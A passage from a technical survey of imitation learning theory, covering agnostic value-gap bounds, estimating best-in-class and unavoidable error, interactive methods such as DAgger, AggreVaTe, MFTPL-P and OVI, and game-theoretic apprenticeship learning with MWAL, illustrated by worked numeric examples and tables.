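Counting departures only makes sense for discrete actions. A learned steering angle almost never matches the demonstrated one exactly, so every policy would have an error near 1. Measuring the distance between the actions instead does not restore the quadratic bound, because *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in stable systems.

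### The agnostic bound for active imitation

Judah and colleagues state an agnostic bound for a learner that chooses which states the demonstrator labels. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and runs for H rounds. In each round it runs its latest policy in a simulator, asks the demonstrator for the right action in some of the states this policy reaches, and trains a new policy on the answers.

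If the class contains the demonstrator and each round achieves an error of at most ε, the value gap is at most H³·ε. Each round extends the agreement with the demonstrator by one step and lowers the probability of agreement by at most Hε. After H rounds, the final policy agrees with the demonstrator on whole trajectories with probability at least 1 − H²·ε, and on each remaining trajectory the loss in value is at most H.

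Without realizability, the bound becomes

V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ H³·(ε* + ε).

For each policy in the class, there is a lowest disagreement with the demonstrator that any policy in the class can achieve on the states the first policy visits. ε* is the largest of these minimums. The definition has to cover the worst case because nobody knows in advance which policies the algorithm will pass through. A class can therefore have a large ε* even if it imitates the demonstrator well on the demonstrator's own states. Judah and colleagues only outline the proof, and note that the bound for passive imitation changes in a similar way.

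With H = 50 and ε* = 0.02, the bound is 2,500, and it stays empty until ε* falls below 1/H², or 0.0004. In the pole-balancing task, with episodes of 5,000 steps, the bound is empty for any error above 4·10⁻⁸. But a practical variant of the algorithm reached optimal performance after 30 to 35 queries, while a learner that followed the demonstrator's trajectories needed about 100 to come close. The bound doesn't account for the fact that a push in the wrong direction can often be corrected at the next step.

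### Estimating the best-in-class error

The best-in-class error determines whether the bound is vacuous, so that error is worth estimating before collecting more data. It lies between the training error and the held-out error.

Suppose the learner finds the policy in its class with the lowest disagreement on the training trajectories. Its training error is at most that of the best policy in the class, so on average it is a lower estimate of the best policy's true error. The learned policy's true error cannot be below the best policy's, so its held-out error is on average an upper estimate.

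Each end of the interval needs a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) for sampling error, where n is the number of trajectories in the relevant set. The margin does not depend on the size of the policy class, because each end involves only one policy, and that policy does not depend on the data used to evaluate it. With 10,000 trajectories in each set and δ = 0.025 at each end, the margin is about 0.014. If the training error is 0.20 and the held-out error is 0.22, the best-in-class error is between 0.186 and 0.234, with 95% confidence.

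The lower end is valid only if training found the minimum. A neural network may stop at a training error of 0.20 because of poor optimization, even though its class contains a better policy. A very large network can instead memorize the training data, and the bracket then starts at zero.

### Labelling the same states twice

A high best-in-class error can come from a class that is too limited or from a demonstrator who acts inconsistently. To separate the two, one can draw states from the demonstrations and collect two independent labels for each. The rate d at which the two labels differ is an upper bound on the error that no deterministic policy can avoid, however large the class.

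For two actions, let p be the probability that the demonstrator chooses the first action in a given state, and let m be the smaller of p and 1 − p. Any deterministic policy is wrong in this state with a probability of at least m, so the unavoidable error is the average of m over states. Two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2m(1 − m). Since m is at most 1/2, the factor 1 − m lies between 1/2 and 1, and therefore

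m ≤ 2m(1 − m) ≤ 2m.

Averaging over states, d is at least the unavoidable error and at most twice that error. Rearranged,

d/2 ≤ unavoidable error ≤ d.

The same bracket holds for more than two actions. It also holds if two people, each responsible for half the demonstrations, supply one label each.

If the labels differ in 18% of states, the unavoidable error lies between 0.09 and 0.18. Three situations with the same d = 0.18 show why the range is this wide:

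| Source of the two labels | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|
| Two consistent people who always differ in 18% of states and always agree elsewhere | 0.09 |
| One person who plays the less usual action 10% of the time in every state | 0.10 |
| One person who flips a fair coin in 36% of states and is consistent elsewhere | 0.18 |

A third label from the same person would not separate the last two rows, because the probability that three labels are not all the same is 3p(1 − p), which averages 1.5·d for any demonstrator. A fourth label would separate them, because the four labels split evenly in about 4.9% of states in the 10% case and 13.5% in the coin-flip case.

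The error due to the class is the best-in-class error minus the unavoidable error. With a best-in-class error between 0.186 and 0.234 and d = 0.18, it is between 0.006 and 0.144, ignoring sampling error in d. If further labels supported the 10% case, the class would account for 0.086 to 0.134, and a richer class would be worth trying. In the coin-flip case, the class would account for at most 0.054, and most of the error would remain with any class.

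Relabelling can mislead in two ways. People who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes d too small. People may also notice something the learner cannot, such as a sound that the sensors missed. Their labels may then be perfectly consistent even though the learner cannot predict them. The resulting error looks like a limitation of the class, but no class that uses the same sensors can remove it.

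The test also gives a quick check on the quadratic bound. If d is at least 2/H, the unavoidable error is at least 1/H, and the bound is vacuous for every class of deterministic policies. With H = 50, this happens when two labels differ in at least 4% of states.

### Counting whole trajectories and allowing the learner to stop

The union bound in the proof is loose when departures cluster. With an error of 0.02 over 50 steps, independent departures affect 64% of trajectories. If departures instead occur at 40% of the steps in each affected trajectory, only 5% of trajectories have any. A lemma by Judah and colleagues bounds the value gap by H times the share of trajectories with any departure, which gives 32 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The per-step bound is 50 in both.

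*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) uses this trajectory-level loss for a learner that must act in a changed environment. The learner has m demonstrations with actions from a training environment and n recordings from a test environment that show only the states the demonstrator visited. For instance, a car company may have full steering data from one city and only dashcam footage from another. The dynamics of the two environments may differ arbitrarily, so the learner is allowed to stop in the middle of an episode when it can no longer infer what to do from its data.

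Two quantities measure success. The stopping rate is the probability that the learner stops during an episode in the training environment, where it should rarely need to. The stopped regret is the learner's extra cost over the demonstrator in the test environment, counted only until it stops. A learner that always stopped immediately would have zero regret but a stopping rate of 1, so a useful guarantee has to bound both.

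When the demonstrator may lie outside the class, the benchmark is Δ. Each policy in the class is scored by the probability that it ever departs from the demonstrator along the demonstrator's trajectories, using the larger of its values in the two environments. Δ is the lowest score in the class, so a small Δ requires a single policy that imitates well in both environments.

The algorithm first picks the policy that departs from the demonstrated action in the fewest training trajectories, then chooses K other policies from the class as validators. The learner follows the first policy and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. The validators should rarely depart in the training data, but they should disagree with the first policy early in test trajectories where it might be wrong. A penalty Λ on training departures balances these two aims.

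With unlimited data, Goel and colleagues' guarantee reduces to

stopping rate ≤ (K + 1)·Δ + 1/Λ

stopped regret ≤ C·(Δ + Λ·Δ + 1/K),

where C is the largest possible total cost of an episode. More validators catch more mistakes, which reduces the term 1/K, but each adds its own departures to the false alarms. With K = Λ the two expressions are equal, apart from the factor C, and the best choice is about 1/√Δ. For Δ = 0.01 and K = Λ = 10, the learner may stop in up to 21% of training episodes and lose up to 21% of C. The guarantee is empty once Δ reaches 1/6.

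The bound therefore depends on the square root of the best-in-class error Δ, so even a small Δ weakens it considerably. If the environment did not change and the learner never stopped, a policy with Δ = 0.01 would lose at most 1% of the maximum. The horizon affects the bound only through C and possibly the size of the class. Finite data add terms of order (log N/m)^(1/5) and (log N/n)^(1/3) for a class of N policies, up to logarithmic factors. For a thousand policies, reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 690,000 labelled trajectories, ignoring constants.

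The guarantee holds on average over a random choice of validators. When the class contains the demonstrator, Goel and colleagues combine several sets of validators to get a guarantee that holds with high probability. Without that assumption, each additional set would add false alarms in proportion to Δ, so they use only one. They leave open how to compute the validators efficiently in this setting.

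They tested a different version of the method on a simulated lunar landing, with wind added in the test environment. This version chooses three validators heuristically, uses a randomizing demonstrator, and hands control to the demonstrator instead of ending the episode. Over 20 trials with 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled trajectories each, the learner with suitable settings almost never handed over control in the windless environment but still did so often in the wind.

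The guarantee for the misspecified case applies only if the demonstrator and all policies in the class are deterministic. Δ would be very large for an inconsistent demonstrator anyway. If a person takes the less common of two actions 10% of the time in every state, any deterministic policy departs from their behaviour in at least 99% of 50-step trajectories. Goel and colleagues have a version for randomized policies, which adds up small differences in action probabilities along the trajectory, but it assumes that the class contains the demonstrator.

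## Querying the demonstrator on the learner's own states

Behaviour cloning trains only on states that the demonstrator visits, so its data may not show how to recover from a wrong action. An interactive learner runs its own policy and queries the demonstrator for actions in the states it reaches. This can reduce the factor H² in the bound on lost value to μ·H, where μ is the most value that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over right after it. However, the guarantee is still relative to the policy in the class that best imitates the demonstrator, and another policy in the class can be far better.

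### DAgger as online learning

Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known interactive method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). In the first round the demonstrator acts, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded actions. Each later round has three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it visits.
2. The demonstrator labels each of these states with the action they would take there.
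3. The learner adds the labels to the data from all earlier rounds and trains a new policy on the whole dataset.

After N rounds, the learner returns the policy that does best on validation data, or one of the N policies picked at random. The demonstrator may choose some of the actions in early rounds, because a poor first policy would otherwise visit many states that later policies never reach.

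Ross and colleagues treat this procedure as online learning. In round n, the learner commits to a policy π_n before seeing the states that policy visits. The loss F_n(π) of a policy π is its rate of disagreement with the demonstrator on those states. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss in past rounds, a rule that fails on alternating labels. Ross and colleagues therefore assume a strongly convex loss, for which the rule has low regret. Zero-one loss is not convex, and Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, point out that minimizing a convex substitute can produce a very different policy from minimizing zero-one loss when the class does not contain the demonstrator.

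### The performance difference lemma

The link between these losses and value is an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let Q_D(s, a) be the demonstrator's value function, the expected total reward if the demonstrator takes over after action a in state s. Let V_D(s) be the expected total if the demonstrator also chooses the action in s. The difference V_D(s) − Q_D(s, a) is the price of action a. The lemma states that

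V(demonstrator) − V(learner) = H × the average price of the learner's actions in the states the learner visits.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives a short proof of the lemma. Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes the episode. The expected reward is the demonstrator's value when t = 0 and the learner's value when t = H. Raising t by one changes who acts at a single step. In both cases, the learner's own actions lead to the state at that step, and the demonstrator acts afterwards. The expected reward therefore falls by the total reward lost by taking the learner's action at that step instead of the demonstrator's, averaged over the states the learner reaches. Adding up the H changes gives the lemma.

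Now suppose that no action in any state has a price above μ, the recoverability constant. If the demonstrator is deterministic, an action that agrees with theirs has a price of zero, so the value gap is at most μ·H times the learner's disagreement on its own states. For a policy picked at random from the N rounds, the expected disagreement is the average of F_n(π_n). By the definition of regret, this average equals that of the best fixed policy in hindsight plus the regret per round. Therefore

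V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ μ·H·(best-in-class error on the visited states + regret/N).

Suppose H is 50, each step earns at most 1, and the demonstrator can undo any mistake within three steps, so μ is at most 3. With a best-in-class error of 0.02 and an average regret of 0.01, the bound is 4.5. With the same numbers, the bound for behaviour cloning is 75, above the maximum possible gap of 50. The interactive bound becomes vacuous only when the two terms sum to 1/μ, here one third, compared with 1/H for behaviour cloning.

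If one action can ruin the episode, μ is as large as H and interaction gives no improvement. In the start-button example, waiting at the first step loses all 50 points, so μ = 50. "Always wait" disagrees with the demonstrator in only 2% of states, no matter which of the two policies visited them, so DAgger chooses it and earns no points.

### What the bound means for a suboptimal demonstrator

The regret term measures only how well the learner fits the demonstrator's labels, so it does not depend on how good the demonstrator is. It shrinks with more rounds if the online algorithm is no-regret.

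The best-in-class error is the lowest rate at which any single policy in the class disagrees with the demonstrator on the states from all N rounds combined. As in behaviour cloning, the demonstrator's inconsistency and mistakes can both raise it. It also depends on which policies the algorithm tries, so it is unknown before training. Afterwards, the lowest training error on the combined dataset gives an estimate. A human demonstrator may label unfamiliar states less consistently than familiar ones, and the best-in-class error can then be higher than it would be on their own trajectories.

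The recoverability constant μ depends on the demonstrator, the environment and the reward. Ross and colleagues note that it stays small if the demonstrator gets back within a few steps to states like those they would have visited anyway. But it can also be small because the demonstrator is bad. If the demonstrator never earns more than 5 from any state, μ is at most 5, because a mistake cannot lose more than the demonstrator would have earned. The value gap cannot exceed 5 either, so the bound again becomes vacuous at an error of 1/H.

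When the demonstrator is suboptimal, some departures from its actions increase reward, such as braking where the demonstrator would have hit a wall. Zero-one loss still counts these departures as errors, so the bound remains valid but overstates the gap. The bound also extends to demonstrators who randomize if μ is redefined as the largest difference in Q_D between an action the demonstrator might take and any other action in the same state.

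### AggreVaTe and the price of each mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the demonstrator as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a learner driving near a cliff. If the demonstrator would go straight after leaving the road, a policy that drives off the edge at once can easily agree with the demonstrator from then on, so DAgger may learn it.

Their alternative, AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), estimates the price of each action. The learner runs its current policy up to a random step, tries some action there and hands control to the demonstrator for the rest of the episode. It records the total reward from the random step onwards, adds this to the data from earlier rounds, and trains a policy to choose actions with high recorded totals. The average price replaces the disagreement rate as the loss, so the constant μ drops out:

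V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ H·(lowest average price in the class on the visited states + regret/N).

If the demonstrator is suboptimal, the lowest average loss can be negative. When it is, the learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator once its regret is small enough. DAgger's bound never gives this guarantee, because a disagreement rate cannot be negative.

The clinic example has a single step, so a policy's average loss in AggreVaTe is its value gap to the demonstrator. AggreVaTe therefore picks the best policy in the class, which is "always B" if drug B works in urgent cases and "always A" if drug A does. DAgger picks "always A" either way because it does not observe rewards.

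AggreVaTe uses a whole episode for each estimate, while DAgger gets up to H labels from one episode. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

### Why the learner has to leave its class

Both bounds need an algorithm with low regret. In ordinary online learning, exponential weights achieves this for any finite class by drawing a policy at random in each round. Li and Zhang prove that proper learners, which pick each π_n from the class, cannot guarantee low regret here. For every horizon H of at least 3, there is an environment, a deterministic demonstrator and a policy class for which any proper learner's regret grows in proportion to N. In the construction, each policy disagrees with the demonstrator in at least (H − 1)/H of the states it visits, but some fixed policy disagrees in at most half of the states from all rounds combined.

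In a three-step example, the class contains "always left" and "always right". The demonstrator goes left at the first step. At the other two steps, they choose the opposite of whatever the first move was, so after a first move to the left they go right twice.

| How the learner acts | Disagreement on its own states | Best fixed policy on the same states | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| always left in every episode | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
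| always right in every episode | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| always left in 3/4 of episodes, always right in the rest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| left with probability 3/4, drawn anew at each step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The regret is at least 0.25 per round, however the episodes are divided between the two policies. Exponential weights normally works because each round's losses do not depend on which policy the algorithm draws. Here the drawn policy determines which states appear, and it always does badly on those states.

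The policy in the last row is outside the class because it draws a new member at every step, so it may go right after first moving left. A learner that can use such mixtures is called improper. On a given set of states, a mixture's disagreement is the weighted average of its members' disagreements, so the learner only has to choose the weights. The exponential weights algorithm can do this with its usual low regret if the learner draws a new member according to the weights at every step, instead of drawing one for the whole episode.

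Keeping a weight for every policy is impractical for large classes. Li and Zhang instead give algorithms that access the class only through a subroutine that finds the policy with the lowest loss on a given dataset. These algorithms need a small set of states such that any two policies in the class differ on at least one of them, and only a few classes are known to have such a set. To bring the regret part of the bound below ε, the algorithms need on the order of μ²H²/ε² labels, whereas behaviour cloning needs H⁴/ε² for the corresponding part of its bound. For H = 50 and μ = 3, the algorithms need about 280 times fewer labels, if the other factors are equal.

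A stricter kind of regret compares each π_n with the best policy for that round's states. Keeping this regret low would allow a smaller best-in-class error, because the best policy can differ from round to round. But Li and Zhang show that no efficient algorithm can do so in general unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for a class of problems widely believed to be hard, including finding Nash equilibria in two-player games.

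### A guarantee for general classes

*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) replaces the condition on the policy class with one on the states. Its algorithm, MFTPL-P, can draw states from a covering distribution. The condition is that no policy in the class, or mixture of such policies, visits any state more than 1/σ times as often as this distribution produces it.

In each round, MFTPL-P draws a random number of states from the covering distribution, gives them random action labels and adds them to the real data. It then finds the policy in the class with the fewest errors on the combined data. It does this E times with fresh random labels, and the round's policy picks one of the E policies anew at every step. The random labels make the E policies differ, so that they approximate a mixture with low regret. The algorithm then runs the round's policy, asks the demonstrator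 to label some of the visited states, and starts the next round.

For A actions and a class of B policies, the number of labels needed to bring the regret part of the bound below ε is of order

μ²H²·√(A·log B) / (ε²·√σ),

up to logarithmic factors. With H = 50, μ = 3, two actions, a thousand policies, σ = 0.01 and ε = 5, this is about 33,000 labels, ignoring constants. The number of policies that the algorithm has to train is of order μ⁴H⁴·A²·(log B)²/(ε⁴·σ), or about 15 billion in the same example. So the guarantee shows that few labels can be enough, but it does not describe a procedure anyone would run. It also leaves the best-in-class error untouched.

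Li and Zhang ran a smaller version with 25 policies per round on simulated robots, with 50 labels per round and ten runs per method. On two tasks they tried linear policies, which cannot represent the demonstrator's neural network. Adding 7 or 15 randomly labelled states usually improved on DAgger, but larger numbers eventually worsened the results. Li and Zhang took the covering states from earlier DAgger runs, which they acknowledge gave their method an unfair advantage.

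They also tested a variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, which needs no covering distribution. It trains each policy on a random resample of the labelled data. With five policies, it beat both DAgger and behaviour cloning on all four tasks, except that DAgger matched it on one task when the class could represent the demonstrator. A single policy trained on the data that the five had collected did about as well as all five, while five policies trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. So the improvement came from the choice of states that the demonstrator labelled. The actions in these tasks are continuous and the training loss was squared error, so the experiments do not test the theorem, which is about discrete actions and zero-one loss.

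### When low regret leads to the worse policy

An algorithm with zero regret can still end up with the worst policy in its class. Ross and Bagnell (2014) give the example of a demonstrator who takes a short road between two cliffs. Even if no policy in the class can stay on this road, AggreVaTe may choose the short road over a longer, safe one. Li and Zhang (2024) state the problem as a proposition with two policies and illustrate it with learning to ski.

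A skier at the top of a mountain chooses between an easy route and a fast one. The easy route earns 0.98 per step whatever the skier does. The fast route requires a difficult turn at the second step. The demonstrator takes the fast route, makes the turn and earns 1 at each of 50 steps. A skier who misses the turn earns 1 for the first step and nothing afterwards.

The class contains one policy that takes the easy route and another that takes the fast route. Both would miss the turn, but they act like the demonstrator in all other states.

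| | Easy-route policy | Fast-route policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value (demonstrator: 50) | 49 | 1 |
| Disagreement on states the easy-route policy visits | 0.02 | 0 |
| Disagreement on states the fast-route policy visits | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Average price on states the easy-route policy visits | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average price on states the fast-route policy visits | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two policies differ only at the top of the mountain, where the fast-route policy agrees with the demonstrator. Every episode starts there, so the fast-route policy's loss is lower by 0.02 in every round, whichever policy visited the states. Each round in which the learner takes the easy route adds 0.02 to its regret. For the regret per round to go to zero, the share of such rounds must also go to zero, so the value converges to 1 instead of 49. The same argument applies to DAgger's disagreement loss and AggreVaTe's loss.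 Mixtures do not help, because nearly all the weight must still move to the fast-route policy.

This is compatible with the guarantee, as the loss from each action under Q_D shows. Taking the easy route loses 1, because the demonstrator would have earned 50 and can now earn only 49. Taking the fast route loses nothing, because under Q_D the demonstrator takes over after the first step and makes the turn. The learner has to make the turn itself, and missing it loses 49. This loss does not count against the fast-route policy in the comparison, because the easy-route policy would make the same mistake in the same state.

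AggreVaTe's bound is exact for both policies. If the learner always takes the fast route, its regret is zero, the lowest average loss in the class is 0.98, and the bound is 50 × 0.98 = 49. If it always takes the easy route, its regret per round is 0.02, the lowest average loss is zero, and the bound is 50 × 0.02 = 1. Reducing the regret to zero therefore moves the learner to states where the lowest average loss is 49 times the regret it eliminated. A guarantee on regret alone does not limit this loss, because the best-in-class term changes with the states the learner visits.

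A learner that observes rewards could try both routes. Li and Zhang suspect that finding the best policy in the class may in general be as hard as agnostic reinforcement learning, where the number of episodes can grow exponentially with the horizon. Ross and Bagnell propose a partial remedy that reverses the roles in AggreVaTe. The learner starts in states from an exploration distribution, such as the demonstrator's own states, tries an action and then continues with its current policy. On the mountain, the learner finds that the fast route leads to 1 and the easy route to 49. The guarantee requires the exploration distribution to be close to the distribution of states visited by the policy the learner should match. The demonstrator's states on the fast slope are not close to those on the easy route, so the bound is vacuous here even though the method finds the right answer.

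### Learning the demonstrator's value function

Viano and colleagues assume a class of candidate value functions that contains Q_D, the demonstrator's action-value function, which lets them avoid the limits of a policy class. By the performance difference lemma, the value gap between the demonstrator and the learner is a sum of H terms, one per step. Each term is the average of Q_D over the demonstrator's actions minus its average over the learner's actions, in the states the learner visits. Q_D is unknown, but the learner can estimate this difference for every candidate. If the difference is small for all of them, it is small for Q_D.

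Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), learns how to act one step of the episode at a time. For step h, it does the following:

1. It runs the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps and asks the demonstrator for one action in each state it reaches at step h.
2. Starting from uniformly random actions, it finds the candidate function under which the demonstrator's actions look most superior to its own.
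3. It raises the probability of the actions that this candidate rates highly, and repeats the last two operations K times.
4. It averages the K resulting policies and uses the average for step h from then on.

The states at step h depend only on the earlier steps, so they stay fixed while the algorithm adjusts its actions at step h. This avoids the problem in Li and Zhang's three-step example, where changing the policy also changed the data.

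The number of labels needed grows polynomially with the horizon H and logarithmically with the number of candidate functions, and it doesn't depend on the size of the class needed to describe the demonstrator's policy. With total reward capped at 1, the basic version needs on the order of H⁵·log(A)·log |candidates|/ε⁴ labels. For 50 steps, two actions, a thousand candidates and ε = 0.1, this is about 15 trillion, ignoring constants and further logarithms. A variant that reuses labels needs on the order of H³·log |candidates|/ε², or about 86 million in the same example, but it must run the learner's policy as often as the basic version.

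The demonstrator's value function can be much simpler than their policy. If two actions are equally good in each of 100 states, 2^100 deterministic policies choose between them, all with the same value function. But the assumption that the learner's value class contains Q_D can fail. If the learner lacks a sensor that matters for future reward, there may be no function of its observations that equals Q_D. Viano and colleagues leave misspecified value classes as an open problem, so their guarantee is agnostic about the policy but not about the value function.

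A known reward class could not replace Q_D even with interaction, because rewards indicate which states are worth reaching but not which actions lead to them.

### Why offline learners cannot do the same

A two-step example shows why OVI needs interaction. Going left on the first move leads to room X, and going right leads to room Y. Each room has two buttons, one of which earns a reward of 1. The demonstrator knows the rewarded button in both rooms but always goes left. Under Q_D, both first moves are worth 1, since the demonstrator would earn the reward either way. The two candidate functions differ only in which button they rate highly in room Y.

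The demonstrations never show room Y, so they cannot distinguish the two candidates. A learner that derives its actions from these values has no reason to prefer left, goes right half the time, and then has to guess the button. In at least one of the two possible environments, it loses 1/4 on average, however many demonstrations it has. Viano and colleagues prove the same lower bound of 1/4 for a problem of this size and a broad class of methods that turn value functions into policies. An interactive learner finds out which button to press by visiting room Y and asking the demonstrator once.

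Behaviour cloning succeeds here by copying the move to the left. But suppose there are 1,000 equally likely starting states, and in each one a different, arbitrary move leads to room X. The demonstrator always makes that move. There are still only two candidate value functions, but an offline learner knows which move is safe only in the starting states it has seen, and loses 1/4 on average in the others. To reduce its expected loss to 0.05, it has to see 80% of the starting states, which takes about 1,600 demonstrations. The interactive learner would need only one query, in room Y.

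The general theorem covers every offline algorithm. It shows that for some families of two-step problems with two candidate value functions, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the number of states divided by ε. In these families, the logarithm of the number of possible demonstrator policies also grows with the number of states. An offline learner therefore needs more demonstrations as the demonstrator's policy becomes more complex, even when the value function is simple. The exception is when the demonstrator's own trajectories cover the state space well, a condition Viano and colleagues consider hard to satisfy in practice.

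The experiments compared OVI on four standard control tasks with behaviour cloning, DAgger and SPOIL, an offline method that also learns value functions. The demonstrator was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, but with between 2 and 64 units per layer. Offline methods received ten demonstrations, interactive methods received ten rounds of labels on their own trajectories, and each setting had 50 runs.

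With 64 units, behaviour cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI did best across the range of sizes and performed well even with 2 units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI. These results fit the theory, but network width is only an indirect measure of what a class can represent. The experiments also used a simplified OVI that learns one policy for all steps.

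A further test used an artificial environment with many equally good policies. OVI's value gap shrank much faster than DAgger's, but its trajectories got no closer to the demonstrator's. DAgger's trajectories did get closer, but DAgger needed many more samples to reach a similar value.

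## Matching the demonstrator under every reward in a class

A learner that knows the environment's dynamics can compute the value of any policy under any reward. If it also knows a class of rewards that contains the true one, it can look for a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the class. This form of apprenticeship learning needs no model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

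The problem is a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent then picks the reward in the class under which the learner trails the demonstrator most. The value of the game is

v = max over policies, min over rewards of [ V_r(learner) − V_r(demonstrator) ],

where V_r is the value under reward r. If the reward class contains the true reward, a learner that plays optimally earns at least V(demonstrator) + v.

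The game uses the reward the learner would earn if it acted for the whole episode. In the skiing example, if the class contains only the true reward, the learner therefore takes the easy route that DAgger and AggreVaTe abandon.

### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features with unknown weights. In driving, the features might indicate a collision or the current lane. A policy's feature totals are the expected sums of each feature over an episode, with later steps discounted. The policy's value is the weighted sum of these totals, so two policies with the same totals have the same value whatever the weights are.

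Their algorithm repeatedly finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats all earlier policies by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights. Once the margin is below ε, some mixture of the policies has feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. The weights need not resemble the true reward.

The learner's performance ends up close to the demonstrator's, whether that is good or bad. In a driving-simulator experiment, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learned policy.

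### Beating the demonstrator when the signs are known

A designer often knows whether a feature is good or bad without knowing how much it matters. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, use this knowledge by restricting the opponent to non-negative weights that sum to one. Each feature must be defined so that more of it is better.

Suppose there are two features, and the demonstrator's totals are (0.6, 0.4). One available policy has totals of (1, 0.3) and another has (0.3, 1). Either policy alone can do worse than the demonstrator. The first trails by 0.1 if only the second feature counts, and the second trails by 0.3 if only the first does. A learner that plays the first policy in 9/14 of episodes and the second in the rest has average totals of (0.75, 0.55). It beats the demonstrator by 0.15 on both features, and therefore under every weighting the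 opponent may choose. No mixture guarantees a larger lead, because with equal weights both policies lead by 0.15.

The guarantee applies to average reward. If only the first feature counts, the learner still earns just 0.3 in 5/14 of episodes. One of the two policies must do at least as well as the mixture under the true reward, but the demonstrations don't show which one.

The earlier 60/40 problem is the same game with policies at (1, 0) and (0, 1). There, a learner that exceeds the demonstrator on one feature must fall short on the other, so it does best by copying the demonstrator's frequencies, and v = 0.

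### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

For large problems, it is impractical to list all policies and solve the game directly. Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), instead runs exponential weights over the features:

1. It estimates the demonstrator's feature totals from the demonstrations and gives all features equal weight.
2. It computes an optimal policy for the current weights, along with that policy's feature totals.
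3. It multiplies each feature's weight by β^g and rescales the weights to sum to one. Here β is slightly below 1, and g is the policy's lead over the demonstrator on that feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. After T rounds of the last two steps, it returns a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random at the start of each episode.

The third step shifts weight to features on which the learner is behind the demonstrator. In the example, playing the first policy raises the weight of the second feature until the second policy becomes optimal. Playing the second policy then raises the weight of the first feature until the first policy is optimal again. Over many rounds, the shares of the two policies approach 9/14 and 5/14.

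The proof combines two facts. In every round, the policy that is optimal for the current weights leads by at least v under those weights, because the learner can achieve v against any weights. The exponential weights algorithm has low regret, so no fixed weighting would have made the learner's average lead much smaller. The mixture therefore leads by almost v under every fixed weighting, including the true one.

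With an effective horizon H and probability at least 1 − δ, the result is

V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v − ε

if T is at least 40.5·H²·log(k)/ε² and the number of demonstrations is at least 18·H²·log(2k/δ)/ε², ignoring errors from planning and from cutting trajectories short. For H = 50, ten features, ε = 5 and 95% confidence, this means about 9,300 rounds and 10,800 demonstrations. If no weighting matches the true reward exactly, but one comes within 0.01 of it in every state, the guarantee weakens by at most 2H × 0.01, or 1.

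The algorithm needs the dynamics to compute the optimal policies and their totals. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates the dynamics from the demonstrations and sends the learner to a worthless dead state whenever it leaves the state-action pairs the demonstrator used often. This version uses on the order of |states|³·|actions|/(8ε³) demonstrations, or 250 million for 100 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, before logarithmic factors.

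### Why the demonstrator's quality does not matter

The theorem doesn't require the demonstrator to be good or consistent. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v stays the same if the opponent must choose a reward first. The learner can then play an optimal policy for that reward, which earns at least as much as any demonstrator. So v is never negative if the learner can use any policy. The algorithm doesn't need the demonstrator's actions either, since it computes the feature totals from the states alone.

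Syed and Schapire tested MWAL against Abbeel and Ng's method on a simulated three-lane highway. The features marked speed as good, and collisions and leaving the road as bad.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
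| Feature matching | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL without a demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

On all three measures, MWAL performed the same with the bad demonstrator as with no demonstrator, so its improvement over that demonstrator came from the designer's knowledge of the signs of the reward weights. If the designer gets a sign wrong, the learner may do worse than the demonstrator, because the opponent can then no longer choose the true weights.

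When the signs are unknown, Syed and Schapire recommend adding a negated copy of each feature. Exceeding the demonstrator on a feature then means falling short on its negation, so the learner can do no better than match the demonstrator exactly. In the two-feature example, it can do this only if it can also play the demonstrator's policy, because the two feature totals add up to 1.3 under any mix of the other two policies but to 1 under the demonstrator's.

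| What the learner knows and can play | Best choice | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Both features are good; the two policies | 9/14 and 5/14 mixture | 0.15 |
| Signs unknown; the two policies and the demonstrator's | demonstrator's policy | 0 |
| Signs unknown; only the two policies | 9/14 and 5/14 mixture | −0.15 |

### When the policy class cannot match the demonstrator

The last row of the table is the misspecified case. The proof that v is never negative fails here because the class may lack an optimal policy for some rewards. The guarantee V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v − ε still holds, but it is weaker if v is negative. In that case the best-in-class error is −v, the amount by which the best mixture in the class falls short of the demonstrator under the worst reward.

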